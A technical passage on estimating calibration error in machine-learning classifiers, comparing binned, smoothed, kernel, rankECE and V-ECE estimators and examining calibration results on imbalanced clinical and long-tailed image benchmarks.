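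These figures imply that the model gave patients with the condition an average risk of about 8% and everyone else about 6%, so it could barely tell the two groups apart. This serious weakness is a refinement error, which recalibration would not fix.

Lechuga López and colleagues then gave more weight to rare positive cases in training and reported better calibration for the underrepresented class. For MedFuse, measured with equal-count bins, the average error for patients with a condition fell from 66 to 40 points. But the error for patients without it rose from 18 to 37, and the overall error rose from 2.9 to 20.3. For the upper respiratory category, the new figures imply an average predicted risk of about 37%, roughly six times the base rate. Class weights usually inflate predicted risks this way without prior correction, and here they made the probabilities worse.

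The study focused on selective prediction, in which a model refers its most uncertain cases to a doctor. Performance on the remaining cases often failed to improve, especially for conditions with a high error among patients who had them. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to miscalibration, but it can also happen with a perfectly calibrated model. The model with two risk groups has an 85% chance of giving a random ill patient a higher risk than a random healthy one, counting ties as half. If it refers every patient with a predicted risk of 8%, its most uncertain predictions, everyone left has the same predicted risk and this chance falls to 50%. For a rare condition, the uncertain cases are usually the ones with the highest risk, so referring them removes the patients the model was best at identifying.

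The overall ECE for each condition is the more relevant measure of calibration here because it compares predicted risks with observed frequencies. The model based on health records had an ECE of 0.98 points for the upper respiratory category. That is small in absolute terms but about a sixth of the base rate, and some of it may be noise.

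## Estimating calibration error without fixed bins

A single outcome gives almost no information about a frequency, so every estimate of calibration error has to combine cases with similar predictions. Binning does this crudely, with arbitrary boundaries. Newer estimators either correct the binned estimate for noise or don't use bins. No estimator is accurate for every population, so each relies on some assumption about how outcome frequencies change with the prediction.

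### Subtracting the expected noise

If a bin holds $n_b$ cases and the true outcome frequency is $c$, chance adds $c(1-c)/n_b$ to the squared gap on average. The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of this amount from each bin:

$$\frac1N\sum_b n_b\left(g_b^2-\frac{o_b\,(1-o_b)}{n_b-1}\right)$$

Here $o_b$ is the observed frequency in bin $b$, and $g_b$ is the gap between it and the mean prediction. The three bins used earlier to illustrate binned ECE give these results:

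| Cases | Squared gap | Expected noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.00250 | 0.00012 | 0.00238 |
| 300 | 0.01000 | 0.00076 | 0.00924 |
| 100 | 0.00250 | 0.00242 | 0.00008 |
| Weighted average | 0.00475 | 0.00054 | 0.00421 |

The RMS calibration error falls from 0.069 to 0.065. The first and last bins have equal gaps, but chance could explain nearly all of the gap in the last one.

Meteorologists devised this correction, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves how much it helps. To estimate the squared error to within half its true value, the plain estimator needs a sample size roughly proportional to the number of bins, while the debiased one needs a sample size proportional to the square root of the number of bins. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 therefore multiplies the required sample by about 100 for the plain estimator and about 10 for the debiased one. The noise terms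 in the plain estimator are all positive and add up, but the subtraction makes some of them negative, so they partly cancel. The proof requires that no bin be nearly empty, which favours equal-count bins.

The correction does not account for real errors that cancel within a bin, and it is exact only for squared gaps. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* offers a heuristic version for absolute gaps. Roelofs and colleagues instead propose increasing the number of equal-count bins as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next.

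### Smoothing instead of binning

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace bins with weighted local averages. They start from the residual of each test case, which is its outcome minus its prediction. They spread each residual over nearby predictions with a bell curve of width $\sigma$, folding back any part of the curve that would extend below 0 or above 1. Then they add up the curves and measure the total area between the result and zero:

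$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_\sigma(t,f_i)\,(y_i-f_i)\right|dt$$

Residuals of opposite sign cancel where their curves overlap, so the area never grows as the width $\sigma$ increases. Exactly one width therefore equals the area it produces, and Smooth ECE is the area at that width. Lane notes that a binary search finds this width efficiently. The analyst has no parameters to set, and a nearly calibrated classifier gets much less smoothing than a badly calibrated one.

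Smooth ECE solves two problems from the previous sections. For the predictions of 49.9% and 50.1%, where a tiny change had raised the ECE from 0 to 0.499, Smooth ECE is 0.020. In the other example, a model predicted 4.6% and 0.6% for its two risk groups, and ten equal-width bins hid its errors. Smooth ECE narrows its bell curves until the groups hardly overlap, and gives the correct value of 0.0068.

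With unlimited data, Smooth ECE is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier and never exceeds the true ECE. Noise in a finite test set still inflates it, because the method takes absolute values of noisy averages. Błasiok and Nakkiran also draw a smooth reliability diagram in which the thickness of the curve shows how many predictions lie at each point.

Lane warns that another measure, also called smooth ECE, smooths the outcomes instead of the residuals and uses a fixed width of 0.01, and that "smooth calibration error" is a third measure.

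### Searching for a function that predicts the residuals

If a classifier is calibrated, its residuals average zero at every prediction, so no function of the prediction can forecast them. Test-function measures turn this into a number by searching a class $\mathcal{W}$ of functions for the one that forecasts the residuals best:

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[w(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\big]$$

The choice of class determines the measure:

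| Functions allowed | Measure |
|---|---|
| Any function with values between −1 and 1 | ECE |
| The same, but changing no faster than the prediction itself | Smooth calibration error |
| 1 or −1 on one interval of predictions, 0 elsewhere | Cutoff calibration error |
| Functions of limited size in a space defined by a kernel | Kernel calibration error |

ECE is hard to estimate because its class is so large. With enough freedom, some function will fit the chance variation in any sample.

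For kernel calibration error, which Widmann and colleagues introduced in 2019, the search has an exact solution. The measure uses a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two predictions are. Its square is the average, over all pairs of test cases, of the product of their residuals and the similarity of their predictions. This average is positive when cases with similar predictions tend to have residuals of the same sign. Kernel calibration error needs no bins, but its size depends on the kernel and is not an average gap in probability, so it works better for testing whether a model is miscalibrated than for describing how large the miscalibration is.

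Smooth calibration error is closely related to the distance from calibration, which is the average amount by which the predictions would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. The classifier that predicts 49.9% and 50.1% is at a distance of at most 0.001, since changing both predictions to 50% would calibrate it. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, write the relationship as

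$$\tfrac18\,(\text{distance})^2\;\le\;\text{smooth calibration error}\;\le\;2\,(\text{distance})$$

Analysts can estimate the distance from calibration reliably from data, but a small distance does not guarantee good decisions. Rossellini and colleagues consider an event that happens 75% of the time. A constant forecast of 75% is calibrated. A forecaster could instead give slightly less than 75% when the event will happen and slightly more when it won't. The distance from calibration is then almost zero, but anyone who acts only on forecasts of at least 75% is wrong every time. If the loss is 0.75 for a false alarm and 0.25 for a missed event, their average loss is 0.375. It would be 0.1875 with the constant forecast, and zero for someone who knew to act only on forecasts below 75%.

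Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error as a compromise. To compute it, an analyst sorts the cases by prediction, finds the unbroken run of cases whose residuals have the largest total in either direction, and divides the size of that total by the number of cases in the dataset. If someone acts whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold that matches their losses, moving the threshold can reduce their average loss by at most twice the cutoff calibration error. ECE gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the gain from any rule, including strange ones such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Rossellini and colleagues argue that nobody would use such rules, so the weaker guarantee is enough in practice.

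They tested this on 100 simulated datasets of 500 cases, using logistic regressions that fitted some datasets better than others. When ECE or cutoff calibration error was small, so was the avoidable loss from decisions made at a 35% threshold. The distance from calibration had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship with that loss.

A later paper, *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), studies the stronger guarantee, which covers every decision rule. It shows that smooth calibration error bounds the avoidable loss only through its square root, so an error of 0.01 guarantees only a loss of at most the order of 0.1. Cutoff calibration error must also be raised to a power, which can be at most two thirds. At two thirds, the estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root.

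### Multiplying neighbouring residuals

RankECE, which Chatterjee and Barber introduced in September 2026, estimates the squared calibration error with very little computation. Suppose two patients have the same predicted risk and their outcomes are independent. If the prediction is right, the product of their residuals averages zero. If it is wrong by $d$, each residual averages $d$ or $-d$, and the product averages $d^2$. Two patients rarely have exactly the same prediction, so rankECE sorts the cases and pairs each one with its neighbour:

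$$\mathrm{rankECE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(Y_{(i)}-Z_{(i)}\big)\big(Y_{(i+1)}-Z_{(i+1)}\big)$$

Here $Z_{(1)}\le\dots\le Z_{(n)}$ are the sorted predictions and $Y_{(i)}$ is the outcome that belongs to $Z_{(i)}$. For five cases, the calculation looks like this:

| Prediction | Outcome | Residual | Product with the next residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.07 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
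| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | |

The products add up to 0.67, so rankECE is 0.67/5 = 0.134, which corresponds to an RMS calibration error of 0.37. If the third outcome had been 0, its residual would be −0.4 and rankECE would be −0.086. Single estimates can therefore be negative, although the expected value never is. (The cutoff calibration error of the five cases in the table is 0.38, from the last four residuals, which add up to 1.9.)

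Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of rankECE never exceeds the squared calibration error, whatever the sample size $n$. The shortfall is at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total variation of the calibration gap. This is the sum of all the gap's rises and falls as the prediction goes from 0 to 1. If the gap rises from 0 to 0.1 and falls back to 0, then $V$ is 0.2, and with 1,000 cases the shortfall is at most 0.0012.

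This makes rankECE good at finding errors that cancel within bins. If the alternating gap from the previous section completes 25 cycles, ten bins capture at most 40% of the squared error, while rankECE with 10,000 cases captures at least 94% on average. In simulations with curved, spiky and rapidly oscillating frequencies, the average rankECE approached the true error quickly as the sample grew, while the binned estimates needed more cases or a lucky choice of bins. On Amazon reviews, rankECE was also the closer estimate for the four language models mentioned earlier, though the ten-bin estimate was good for two of them. Because the true error was unknown there, Chatterjee and Barber compared the estimates with a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

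These comparisons average over 100 repetitions, which hides how noisy a single rankECE estimate is. For a calibrated classifier, the standard error of rankECE is $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2(1-Z)^2]/n}$. With 1,000 cases and predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is 0.0058. The debiased estimator with ten bins has a standard error of about 0.0008, because it averages about 100 residuals per bin before squaring. When the calibration gap changes slowly, a single debiased estimate is therefore much more precise than a single rankECE estimate.

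Dividing rankECE by its standard error gives a test of perfect calibration. In simulations, this test was about as powerful as the best test based on kernel calibration error and ran orders of magnitude faster. The basic formula assumes that no two predictions are equal, but Chatterjee and Barber extend it to handle ties. The method applies only to binary outcomes because probability vectors for several classes have no natural order.

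### Measuring what recalibration gains on held-out cases

V-ECE, by Berta and colleagues, uses the fact that calibration error is the loss that the best recalibration would remove. An analyst splits the test set into five parts and fits a recalibration function on four of them, using only the classifier's predictions and the outcomes. The amount by which this function reduces the loss on the fifth part is an estimate of the calibration error. The analyst repeats this for each part and averages the results.

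No recalibration function can reduce the expected loss by more than the best one, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true error. This holds only because the function is fitted and evaluated on different cases. A poor function lowers the estimate, whereas a noisy fit raises binned ECE. The lower bound also helps in choosing between recalibration functions on real data, because the one with the highest average estimate is closest to the true error. Berta and colleagues used this criterion to select their default, which combines temperature scaling and boosted decision trees.

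The reduction in Brier score estimates the squared calibration error, and the reduction in log loss estimates the calibration part of the NLL. No proper score gives the absolute error that ECE measures. As a small error shrinks, the penalty under an ordinary proper score shrinks faster than the error at almost every prediction, as $(f-C)^2$ does, while the penalty under ECE shrinks in proportion to the error.

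Berta and colleagues solve this by letting the loss depend on the original prediction. If $f$ is that prediction and $z$ the recalibrated one, the binary loss is

$$\ell_f(z,Y)=\mathrm{sign}(z-f)\,(f-Y)$$

The original prediction has a loss of zero, so the estimate is an average of signed residuals, $Y-f$ where recalibration raised the prediction and $f-Y$ where it lowered it. In terms of test functions, the analyst uses some cases to learn whether the residuals tend to be positive or negative, and checks this on others.

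Suppose a classifier predicts 0.30 where the true frequency is 0.40. The absolute error is 0.10 and the squared error is 0.01. The expected estimates depend on the recalibrated prediction as follows:

| Recalibrated prediction | Estimated absolute error | Estimated squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.0125 |
| 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.0019 |
| 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.0096 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.0300 |

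V-ECE underestimates squared error more severely than absolute error, because the recalibration function must output the right frequency to capture squared error but only has to move the prediction in the right direction to capture absolute error.

### Testing the estimators against a known error

Berta and colleagues compared the estimators on the same benchmark that showed the limits of temperature scaling. It uses the predictions of eight kinds of model on 22 binary and 21 multiclass tabular datasets, which gives 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers. For each classifier, they trained a separate model, TabICLv2, to predict the outcome from the classifier's output. They treated TabICLv2's probabilities as the true frequencies and drew new labels from them three times. Each estimator was given only the classifier's predictions and one draw of the labels, for between 915 and 10,177 test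 cases.

For binary absolute error, most estimators fitted on the evaluation data overestimated the true calibration error on 69% to 98% of the draws, while the V-ECE variants did so on 13% to 34%. These figures come from the paper's main text. The appendix tables differ somewhat, with 6% to 27% for the V-ECE variants. The next table uses the appendix figures. Its last column is the sum of an estimator's absolute errors divided by the total true calibration error.

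| Estimator of binary absolute error | Median estimate as a share of the truth | Draws with an overestimate | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, default | 84% | 27% | 22% |
| V-ECE with beta calibration | 84% | 24% | 22% |
| 15 equal-count bins | 121% | 75% | 28% |
| 15 equal-width bins | 133% | 88% | 34% |
| Smooth ECE | 143% | 87% | 37% |
| Kernel regression (KDE-ECE) | 220% | 97% | 88% |

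Beta calibration, a three-parameter recalibration curve, did slightly but significantly better than the default in this setting. Equal-count bins were statistically tied with the default. They take about 0.1 milliseconds per 1,000 cases, compared with 1.6 seconds for V-ECE, so they remain a reasonable choice for estimating binary absolute error if the reader knows that they tend to overestimate it.

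The main text and the tables are also inconsistent on binary squared error. The main text reports that the default V-ECE was significantly more accurate than debiased ECE, but the tables show no significant difference. In the tables, the median estimate was 97% of the true error for debiased ECE and 48% for V-ECE.

The results were clearer with more than two classes, where the default V-ECE was the most accurate estimator for all three errors tested. It overestimated on 5% to 10% of draws according to the main text, but on 0% to 2% according to the tables. It typically recovered 72% of the absolute error, summed over classes, compared with the 30% of squared error reported earlier. The comparison was weak, though, because three of the four other estimators were versions of V-ECE with different recalibration functions, and the fourth, KDE-ECE, overestimated on 99% of draws.

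A more accurate estimator of calibration error does not always rank models better. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models on each dataset by estimated and by true error. For binary absolute error, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.73 for Smooth ECE and 0.62 for V-ECE, although Smooth ECE overestimated the error far more. Overestimating all eight models' errors by the same amount does not change their order. For multiclass classifiers, V-ECE ranked the models best, with a correlation of 0.82 for absolute error, against at most 0.73 for the other estimators.

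The benchmark has other limits. Its "true" frequencies come from TabICLv2, whose estimation noise may make them more irregular than real ones and therefore harder to recover. All the data are tabular, and image classifiers may be miscalibrated in other ways. Many of the binary models were well calibrated, with a median absolute error of 0.012, and all the estimators are least accurate when the error is that small.

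A model can have a low V-ECE and still be poorly calibrated, because the recalibration function may have missed an error. Of the 528 binary draws, 83 gave negative estimates for absolute error and 189 for squared error. Berta and colleagues replace these with zero, which always brings each of these estimates closer to the true error, but the average can then exceed the true error by up to about one standard error.

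### When one class is very rare

Berta and colleagues do not report their results by class share, so we cannot tell from their benchmark whether V-ECE works for rare classes. Chatterjee and Barber measured the accuracy of rankECE in simulations with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some of their simulations of the calibration test had an average prediction of 15%, but these measured how often the test rejected calibration, not how accurate the estimate was.

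The formulas suggest that rankECE would do poorly. The earlier model, which predicts 4.6% and 0.6% for groups with risks of 8% and 0.222%, has a squared calibration error of 0.00013. If its predictions differ just enough to avoid ties, the standard error of rankECE with 10,000 patients is about 0.00024, so the estimate would often be negative. Yet a single equal-count bin would reveal the problem. Among the 1,000 patients with the highest predictions, the model predicts that 46 are ill, but about 80 are, a difference of five standard deviations.

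Smooth ECE would detect this error with 10,000 patients, but small test sets remain a problem. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, noise alone would give it a Smooth ECE of about 0.003 on 1,000 patients, nearly a third of the base rate. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022) calls the poor sample efficiency of calibration estimators a major hurdle, and its own classwise measure was based on only around 200 cases per class.

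Matsubara and colleagues address the problem of scale, which more data would not fix, with the test-based calibration error (TCE). TCE groups the cases into bins whose sizes stay within set limits, and reports the percentage of predictions that a binomial test rejects, given the outcomes in the same bin. With 1,000 cases, the test would reject a prediction of 0.01% where the observed frequency is 1%, but not one of 49% where it is 50%, although both gaps are about one percentage point.

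However, TCE depends on the amount of data as well as the error. With 100,000 cases, the test would reject the prediction of 49% too. If 1,000 patients have a risk of 0.222% and a model predicts half that, the test would reject the prediction less than one time in five. A low TCE for a rare class may therefore mean only that the test set contains too few ill patients.

Smoothing on the log-odds scale could also help, because it puts 0.01% as far from 1% as 1% is from 50%. *How Flawed Is ECE?* analyses a logit-smoothed version of ECE, and Błasiok and Nakkiran extend their theory to distances on this scale. Smoothing this way changes which cases count as neighbours, but the errors for a rare class remain small numbers if the residuals are still differences in probability.

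V-ECE can use log loss, which is sensitive to the ratio between a predicted and a true risk. For the previous section's forecast of 0.1% for everyone when 1% are ill, the calibration error in log loss is 0.014. With 10,000 patients, the estimate's standard error is about 0.0023, so an analyst could measure the calibration error fairly well. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.0073, about half the calibration error, and each round of cross-validation would fit the recalibration function to data that include about eight ill patients.

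Berta and colleagues show that, with several classes, the absolute error can weight each class separately, so rare classes could count for more. But they did not test class weights or the log-loss version against known errors.

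## Results on long-tailed image benchmarks

In most experiments on long-tailed images, researchers train a network on an imbalanced dataset and test it on a balanced one, where accuracy equals balanced accuracy. At an imbalance ratio of 100, CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, has the same class sizes as the 100-class example from earlier sections. ImageNet-LT has 115,846 images in 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 images each. iNaturalist 2018 has 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species.

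Because the training and test class priors differ, a method that corrects for the difference can improve accuracy, NLL and binned ECE at once without making the model any better at recognizing images.

### Low calibration error from nearly uniform predictions

In 2026, Sarkar compared loss functions on a small version of this design, with ten classes, an imbalance ratio of 30 and a network with two hidden layers. The data are synthetic rather than photographs, but the results include all four scores. The table gives averages over five training runs, and its last row is for a forecast that gives every class a probability of 10%.

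| Loss | Balanced accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax | 62.9% | 1.128 | 0.517 | 0.051 |
| Cross-entropy with class weights | 62.8% | 1.158 | 0.514 | 0.058 |
| LDAM (margin loss) | 61.3% | 1.663 | 0.719 | 0.376 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 16.4% | 2.295 | 0.898 | 0.042 |
| CAPM | 16.3% | 2.295 | 0.898 | 0.035 |
| Uniform forecast | 10% | 2.303 | 0.900 | 0 |

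CAPM, a squared-error loss proposed in the paper, weights errors differently by class. Of the trained networks, the one using CAPM has the lowest ECE and almost the lowest accuracy. Its NLL and Brier score are close to the uniform forecast's, and Sarkar concludes that its low ECE reflects predictions with little information. Networks trained with two other losses from the paper also have balanced accuracy near 16%, with ECEs of 0.036 and 0.037.

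The networks with low accuracy may make uniform predictions because of how the experiment chose when to stop training. Sarkar kept the version of each network with the lowest NLL on a balanced validation set. A network that had learned only the class shares of the training data would have an NLL of about 2.83 on that set, worse than the uniform forecast. If a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy learns the class shares before it learns much about the features, this rule will select a version from the very start of training. Ordinary training does much better in the image experiments below, even at higher imbalance ratios, so the gap between 16% and 63% is probably not typical.

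LDAM's result is the reverse of CAPM's. Its accuracy is nearly as high as balanced softmax's, but its ECE is over seven times as large. If LDAM is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin, its average confidence must be about 99% or about 24%. At 99%, the wrong predictions alone would give a Brier score of at least 0.73, so the network was probably underconfident. If so, dividing its logits by a temperature below 1 should remove much of the calibration error.

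### Recalibration as CIFAR-100 becomes more imbalanced

In *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) tested six recalibration methods on five kinds of network. The table gives each method's ECE in percentage points, averaged over the five networks.

| Method | Balanced CIFAR-100 | Imbalance ratio 10 | Imbalance ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
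| None | 8.6 | 20.2 | 48.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.0 | 19.8 | 44.6 |
| AdaTS | 3.8 | 17.3 | 35.1 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 5.4 | 28.9 |
| Group calibration | 3.6 | 8.6 | 26.7 |
| Feature clipping | 2.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Quantile-adaptive temperature scaling (QaTS) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Temperature scaling removed 30% of the calibration error on balanced data but only 9% at an imbalance ratio of 100. A single temperature is usually enough to bring average confidence close to accuracy if the images used to fit it resemble the test images. The two sets differed in the long-tailed experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, who describe the calibration set as highly skewed, while the test set has equal numbers of images from each class.

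In another study, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100-LT was right about 69% of the time on head classes, 39% on middle classes and 10% on tail classes, or 41% overall on the balanced test set. Weighting the three groups by their shares of the training data gives an accuracy of about 62%. A temperature that matched confidence to accuracy on data with those shares could therefore leave the network overconfident by about 20 points on the balanced set. That could explain a large part of the remaining 44.6 points, but there must also be another cause.

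QaTS, Chakraborty and colleagues' method, ranks each prediction's confidence against those on the calibration images and uses a higher temperature for lower ranks. It has only two fitted parameters. More flexible versions did slightly better on balanced data but worse on long-tailed data, probably because they overfitted the parts of the calibration set with few images. Feature clipping, which limits extreme values inside the network, did nearly as well as QaTS on ECE, but it changes the predicted classes and sometimes lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

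None of the six methods uses the known class priors, so the comparison does not show how much prior correction alone would have achieved. It also reports ECE without NLL, so readers cannot tell whether a method improved its calibration by discarding information.

The paper's ImageNet-LT results are hard to trust. For four of the five networks, the ECE before recalibration matches the value for ordinary, balanced ImageNet to two decimal places. The ECE for ResNet-50 is 3.71 points, whereas two other studies found about 14 and 16 points for the same kind of network trained on ImageNet-LT. The reported results may come from networks trained on balanced data.

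### How the test prior decides which method wins

Hong and colleagues tested on both balanced data and versions of the ImageNet-LT test set with different class shares. For the most skewed version, they kept 50 images of the most common training class and progressively fewer of the others, down to about one of the rarest. They also built reversed versions, in which the rarest training classes were the most common. They applied prior correction for each test set.

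| Test set | Ordinary softmax | Balanced softmax | Ordinary, corrected | Balanced, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:1, same order as training | 66.3% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 5:1, same order | 57.1% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 57.3% |
| Balanced | 48.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% | 52.1% |
| 50:1, reversed | 27.9% | 39.7% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

Without correction, the ordinary network is ahead by 3.8 points when the test set is skewed like the training set and behind by 3.9 points when the test set is balanced. With correction, it is ahead or level on all eleven test sets, so mismatched class priors explain the reversal. The remaining differences are about a point or less, and Hong and colleagues used a single random seed, so these differences do not show that either network recognizes images better.

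The appendix gives other scores for the balanced ImageNet-LT test set:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 48.2% | 2.47 | 0.688 | 0.140 |
| Same network, prior correction | 52.8% | 2.17 | 0.615 | 0.057 |
| Balanced softmax | 52.1% | 2.20 | 0.621 | 0.061 |
| Causal Norm | 52.0% | 2.42 | 0.634 | 0.108 |
| LADE | 53.0% | 2.18 | 0.611 | 0.035 |

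The first two rows come from the same network. Prior correction leaves refinement error unchanged, so the 0.30 drop in NLL comes entirely from lower calibration error. Prior correction also cuts ECE by more than half.

LADE, the method the paper proposes, adds a penalty to balanced softmax that keeps the logits from growing without limit. It has the best accuracy, Brier score and ECE. The corrected ordinary network has a better NLL by 0.01, but with only one seed, a difference that small could be due to chance.

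Causal Norm is designed to remove a bias towards common classes that builds up during training. It matches balanced softmax on accuracy, but its NLL is 0.22 higher. Its ECE is also higher, which suggests that miscalibration causes at least part of the NLL gap.

On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50, the order of these two methods reverses. Causal Norm has the lower ECE (0.150 against 0.168) but worse accuracy (48.1% against 49.9%), NLL (2.13 against 2.07) and Brier score (0.689 against 0.673). Lost information is the more likely explanation for its worse NLL and Brier score here, because its confidence is closer to its accuracy than the other method's is.

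Prior correction helped less on this smaller dataset. It reduced the ordinary network's NLL from 2.50 to 2.10 but its ECE only from 0.249 to 0.174. Most of the remaining ECE probably comes from the usual overconfidence of networks that have fitted a small training set. Classwise ECE, which cannot exceed 0.02 here, fell from 0.0068 to 0.0047.

Pretraining does not remove the mismatch. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on Places-LT, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Prior correction raised its accuracy from 31.5% to 38.7%, almost the same as LADE's 38.8%. Accuracy on tail classes rose from 12.5% to 29.6%, while accuracy on head classes fell from 46.4% to 43.0%.

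### Reversals among two-stage methods

*Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification with Stochastic Representations* (Nam, Jang and Lee, 2023) reports accuracy, NLL and ECE for two-stage training methods. The first stage trains the whole network on the imbalanced images. The second freezes all but the last layer, which it retrains or adjusts to reduce bias toward common classes. The test sets are balanced, and each figure is an average over four training runs. In each pair below, the more accurate method has worse NLL, worse ECE or both.

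| Dataset | More accurate method | Less accurate method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | DisAlign | No second stage | 43.4% v 40.5% | 4.685 v 3.202 | 0.413 v 0.333 |
| ImageNet-LT | DisAlign | No second stage | 51.5% v 46.9% | 2.596 v 2.546 | 0.202 v 0.158 |
| ImageNet-LT | Class weights, perturbed features | Class weights | 51.7% v 50.8% | 2.206 v 2.243 | 0.056 v 0.026 |
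| iNaturalist | Learnable weight scaling | Logit adjustment | 70.2% v 69.5% | 1.386 v 1.477 | 0.030 v 0.015 |

DisAlign learns a scale and an offset for each class's logit and applies them more strongly to some images than to others. On CIFAR-100-LT, it raises accuracy by almost three points, but its NLL is worse than 4.605, the NLL of a forecast that assigns 1% probability to each of the 100 classes.

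Miscalibration explains nearly all of the 1.48 gap in NLL between the two methods. Suppose someone kept only DisAlign's top choice for each image, gave it a probability of 43.4%, and divided the rest equally among the other 99 classes. The NLL would fall to 3.29, even though this discards everything else the network predicted. At least 1.40 of DisAlign's NLL is therefore calibration error.

The same calculation is inconclusive for ImageNet-LT, because dividing the remaining probability among 999 classes adds too much to the NLL, but another comparison suggests overconfidence there too. Nam and colleagues also ran DisAlign and their own method on networks whose weights they had averaged over the last part of training. Accuracy was almost identical, at 52.2% for DisAlign and 52.1% for their method, but DisAlign had an NLL of 2.673 and an ECE of 0.215, while their method had 2.130 and 0.037.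 Both methods use the same kind of frozen features, so a large difference in refinement is unlikely.

DisAlign looks better in this table than it should because the network without a second stage still has the training prior in its probabilities, which raises that network's NLL on a balanced test set. When Nam and colleagues retrained the network's last layer with the logit-adjusted loss, the NLL fell from 2.546 to 2.231. This drop is close to the improvement that Hong and colleagues got from prior correction alone.

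The third pair has a different cause. The more accurate method averages the network's weights late in training, then retrains the last layer on features from randomly perturbed copies of the network. Accuracy and NLL improve, but ECE doubles. If ECE is a fair guide to calibration here, refinement error must have fallen by more than NLL did. Choosing by ECE at this stage would have meant rejecting the more informative network. A further step, which trains the last layer on the varied predictions of the perturbed copies, reduced ECE to 0.019 and NLL to 2.133.

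On iNaturalist, logit adjustment has half the ECE of learnable weight scaling (which shrinks the longer weight vectors by a learned amount), but its NLL is 0.091 higher. Logit adjustment's outputs probably carry less information, since overconfidence in the top class cannot explain the higher NLL. But errors in the probabilities of lower-ranked classes could also raise NLL, and top-label ECE would not detect them.

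Calibration can also fail through underconfidence. *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhong, Cui et al., 2021) proposes MiSLAS, which uses mixup in the first training stage and softened labels in the second. On CIFAR-100-LT, the softened labels give the true class a weight of only 60% for images from the largest class and 90% for images from the smallest. MiSLAS also updates the network's normalization statistics for balanced data. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it reached an accuracy of 47.0% and an ECE of 4.8 points, compared with 44.2% and 22.5 points for weight scaling with mixup.

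On iNaturalist, MiSLAS had an accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network with mixup and a retrained last layer, but its ECE was 7.7 points, compared with 1.8 for the other network. Zhong and colleagues note that MiSLAS was underconfident on this dataset. Weight scaling was underconfident there too, even without softened labels. A temperature below 1 would probably correct much of this underconfidence, so MiSLAS's higher ECE here is a poor reason to prefer the less accurate network.

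In another of their experiments, weight scaling had an accuracy of 52.0% on ImageNet-LT whether mixup was used in the first stage only or in both stages. Its ECE was 2.2 points with mixup in the first stage only and 8.0 points with mixup in both.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that networks trained on long-tailed data are more overconfident than those trained on balanced data. Their reliability diagrams support this, but imbalance itself may account for only part of the difference. CIFAR-100-LT has about a fifth as many images as CIFAR-100, which makes overfitting more likely, and its training class distribution no longer matches that of the test set.

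### Whether networks are overconfident about rare classes

Zhong and colleagues found that networks were more likely to be overconfident about head and middle classes than about tail classes, contrary to a common claim. Their evidence is a plot of predicted probabilities for classes grouped by number of training images. They do not state whether they assigned images to these groups by true or predicted class. High probabilities alone do not prove overconfidence, because networks are also more accurate on head classes.

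In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100. They chose a temperature that made average confidence match overall accuracy on a balanced validation set. When they grouped images by predicted class, predictions of common classes were still overconfident, while predictions of rare classes were underconfident.

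A change of prior is enough to produce this pattern, and grouping by true class can reverse it. Suppose 90% of training images belong to a head class and 10% to a tail class. A network gives ten images in eleven a 95% chance of being head, and the rest a 60% chance of being tail. It is perfectly calibrated on data with the training prior. On a balanced test set, the same network gives these results:

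| Images grouped by | Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Head | 95% | 68% |
| Predicted class | Tail | 60% | 93% |
| True class | Head | 94% | 96% |
| True class | Tail | 76% | 55% |

On balanced data, the network is overconfident when it predicts the head class and underconfident when it predicts the tail class. Its head predictions include many tail images, so they are wrong more often than they were in training. It predicts the tail class only when the features are strong enough to overcome the training prior, so these predictions are nearly always right. When images are grouped by true class instead, the network looks overconfident on the tail class, because that group includes all the tail images it confidently mistook for head images.

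Only grouping by predicted class measures calibration, so the clinical study by Lechuga López and colleagues, which grouped patients by true class, does not contradict the finding on CIFAR-10.

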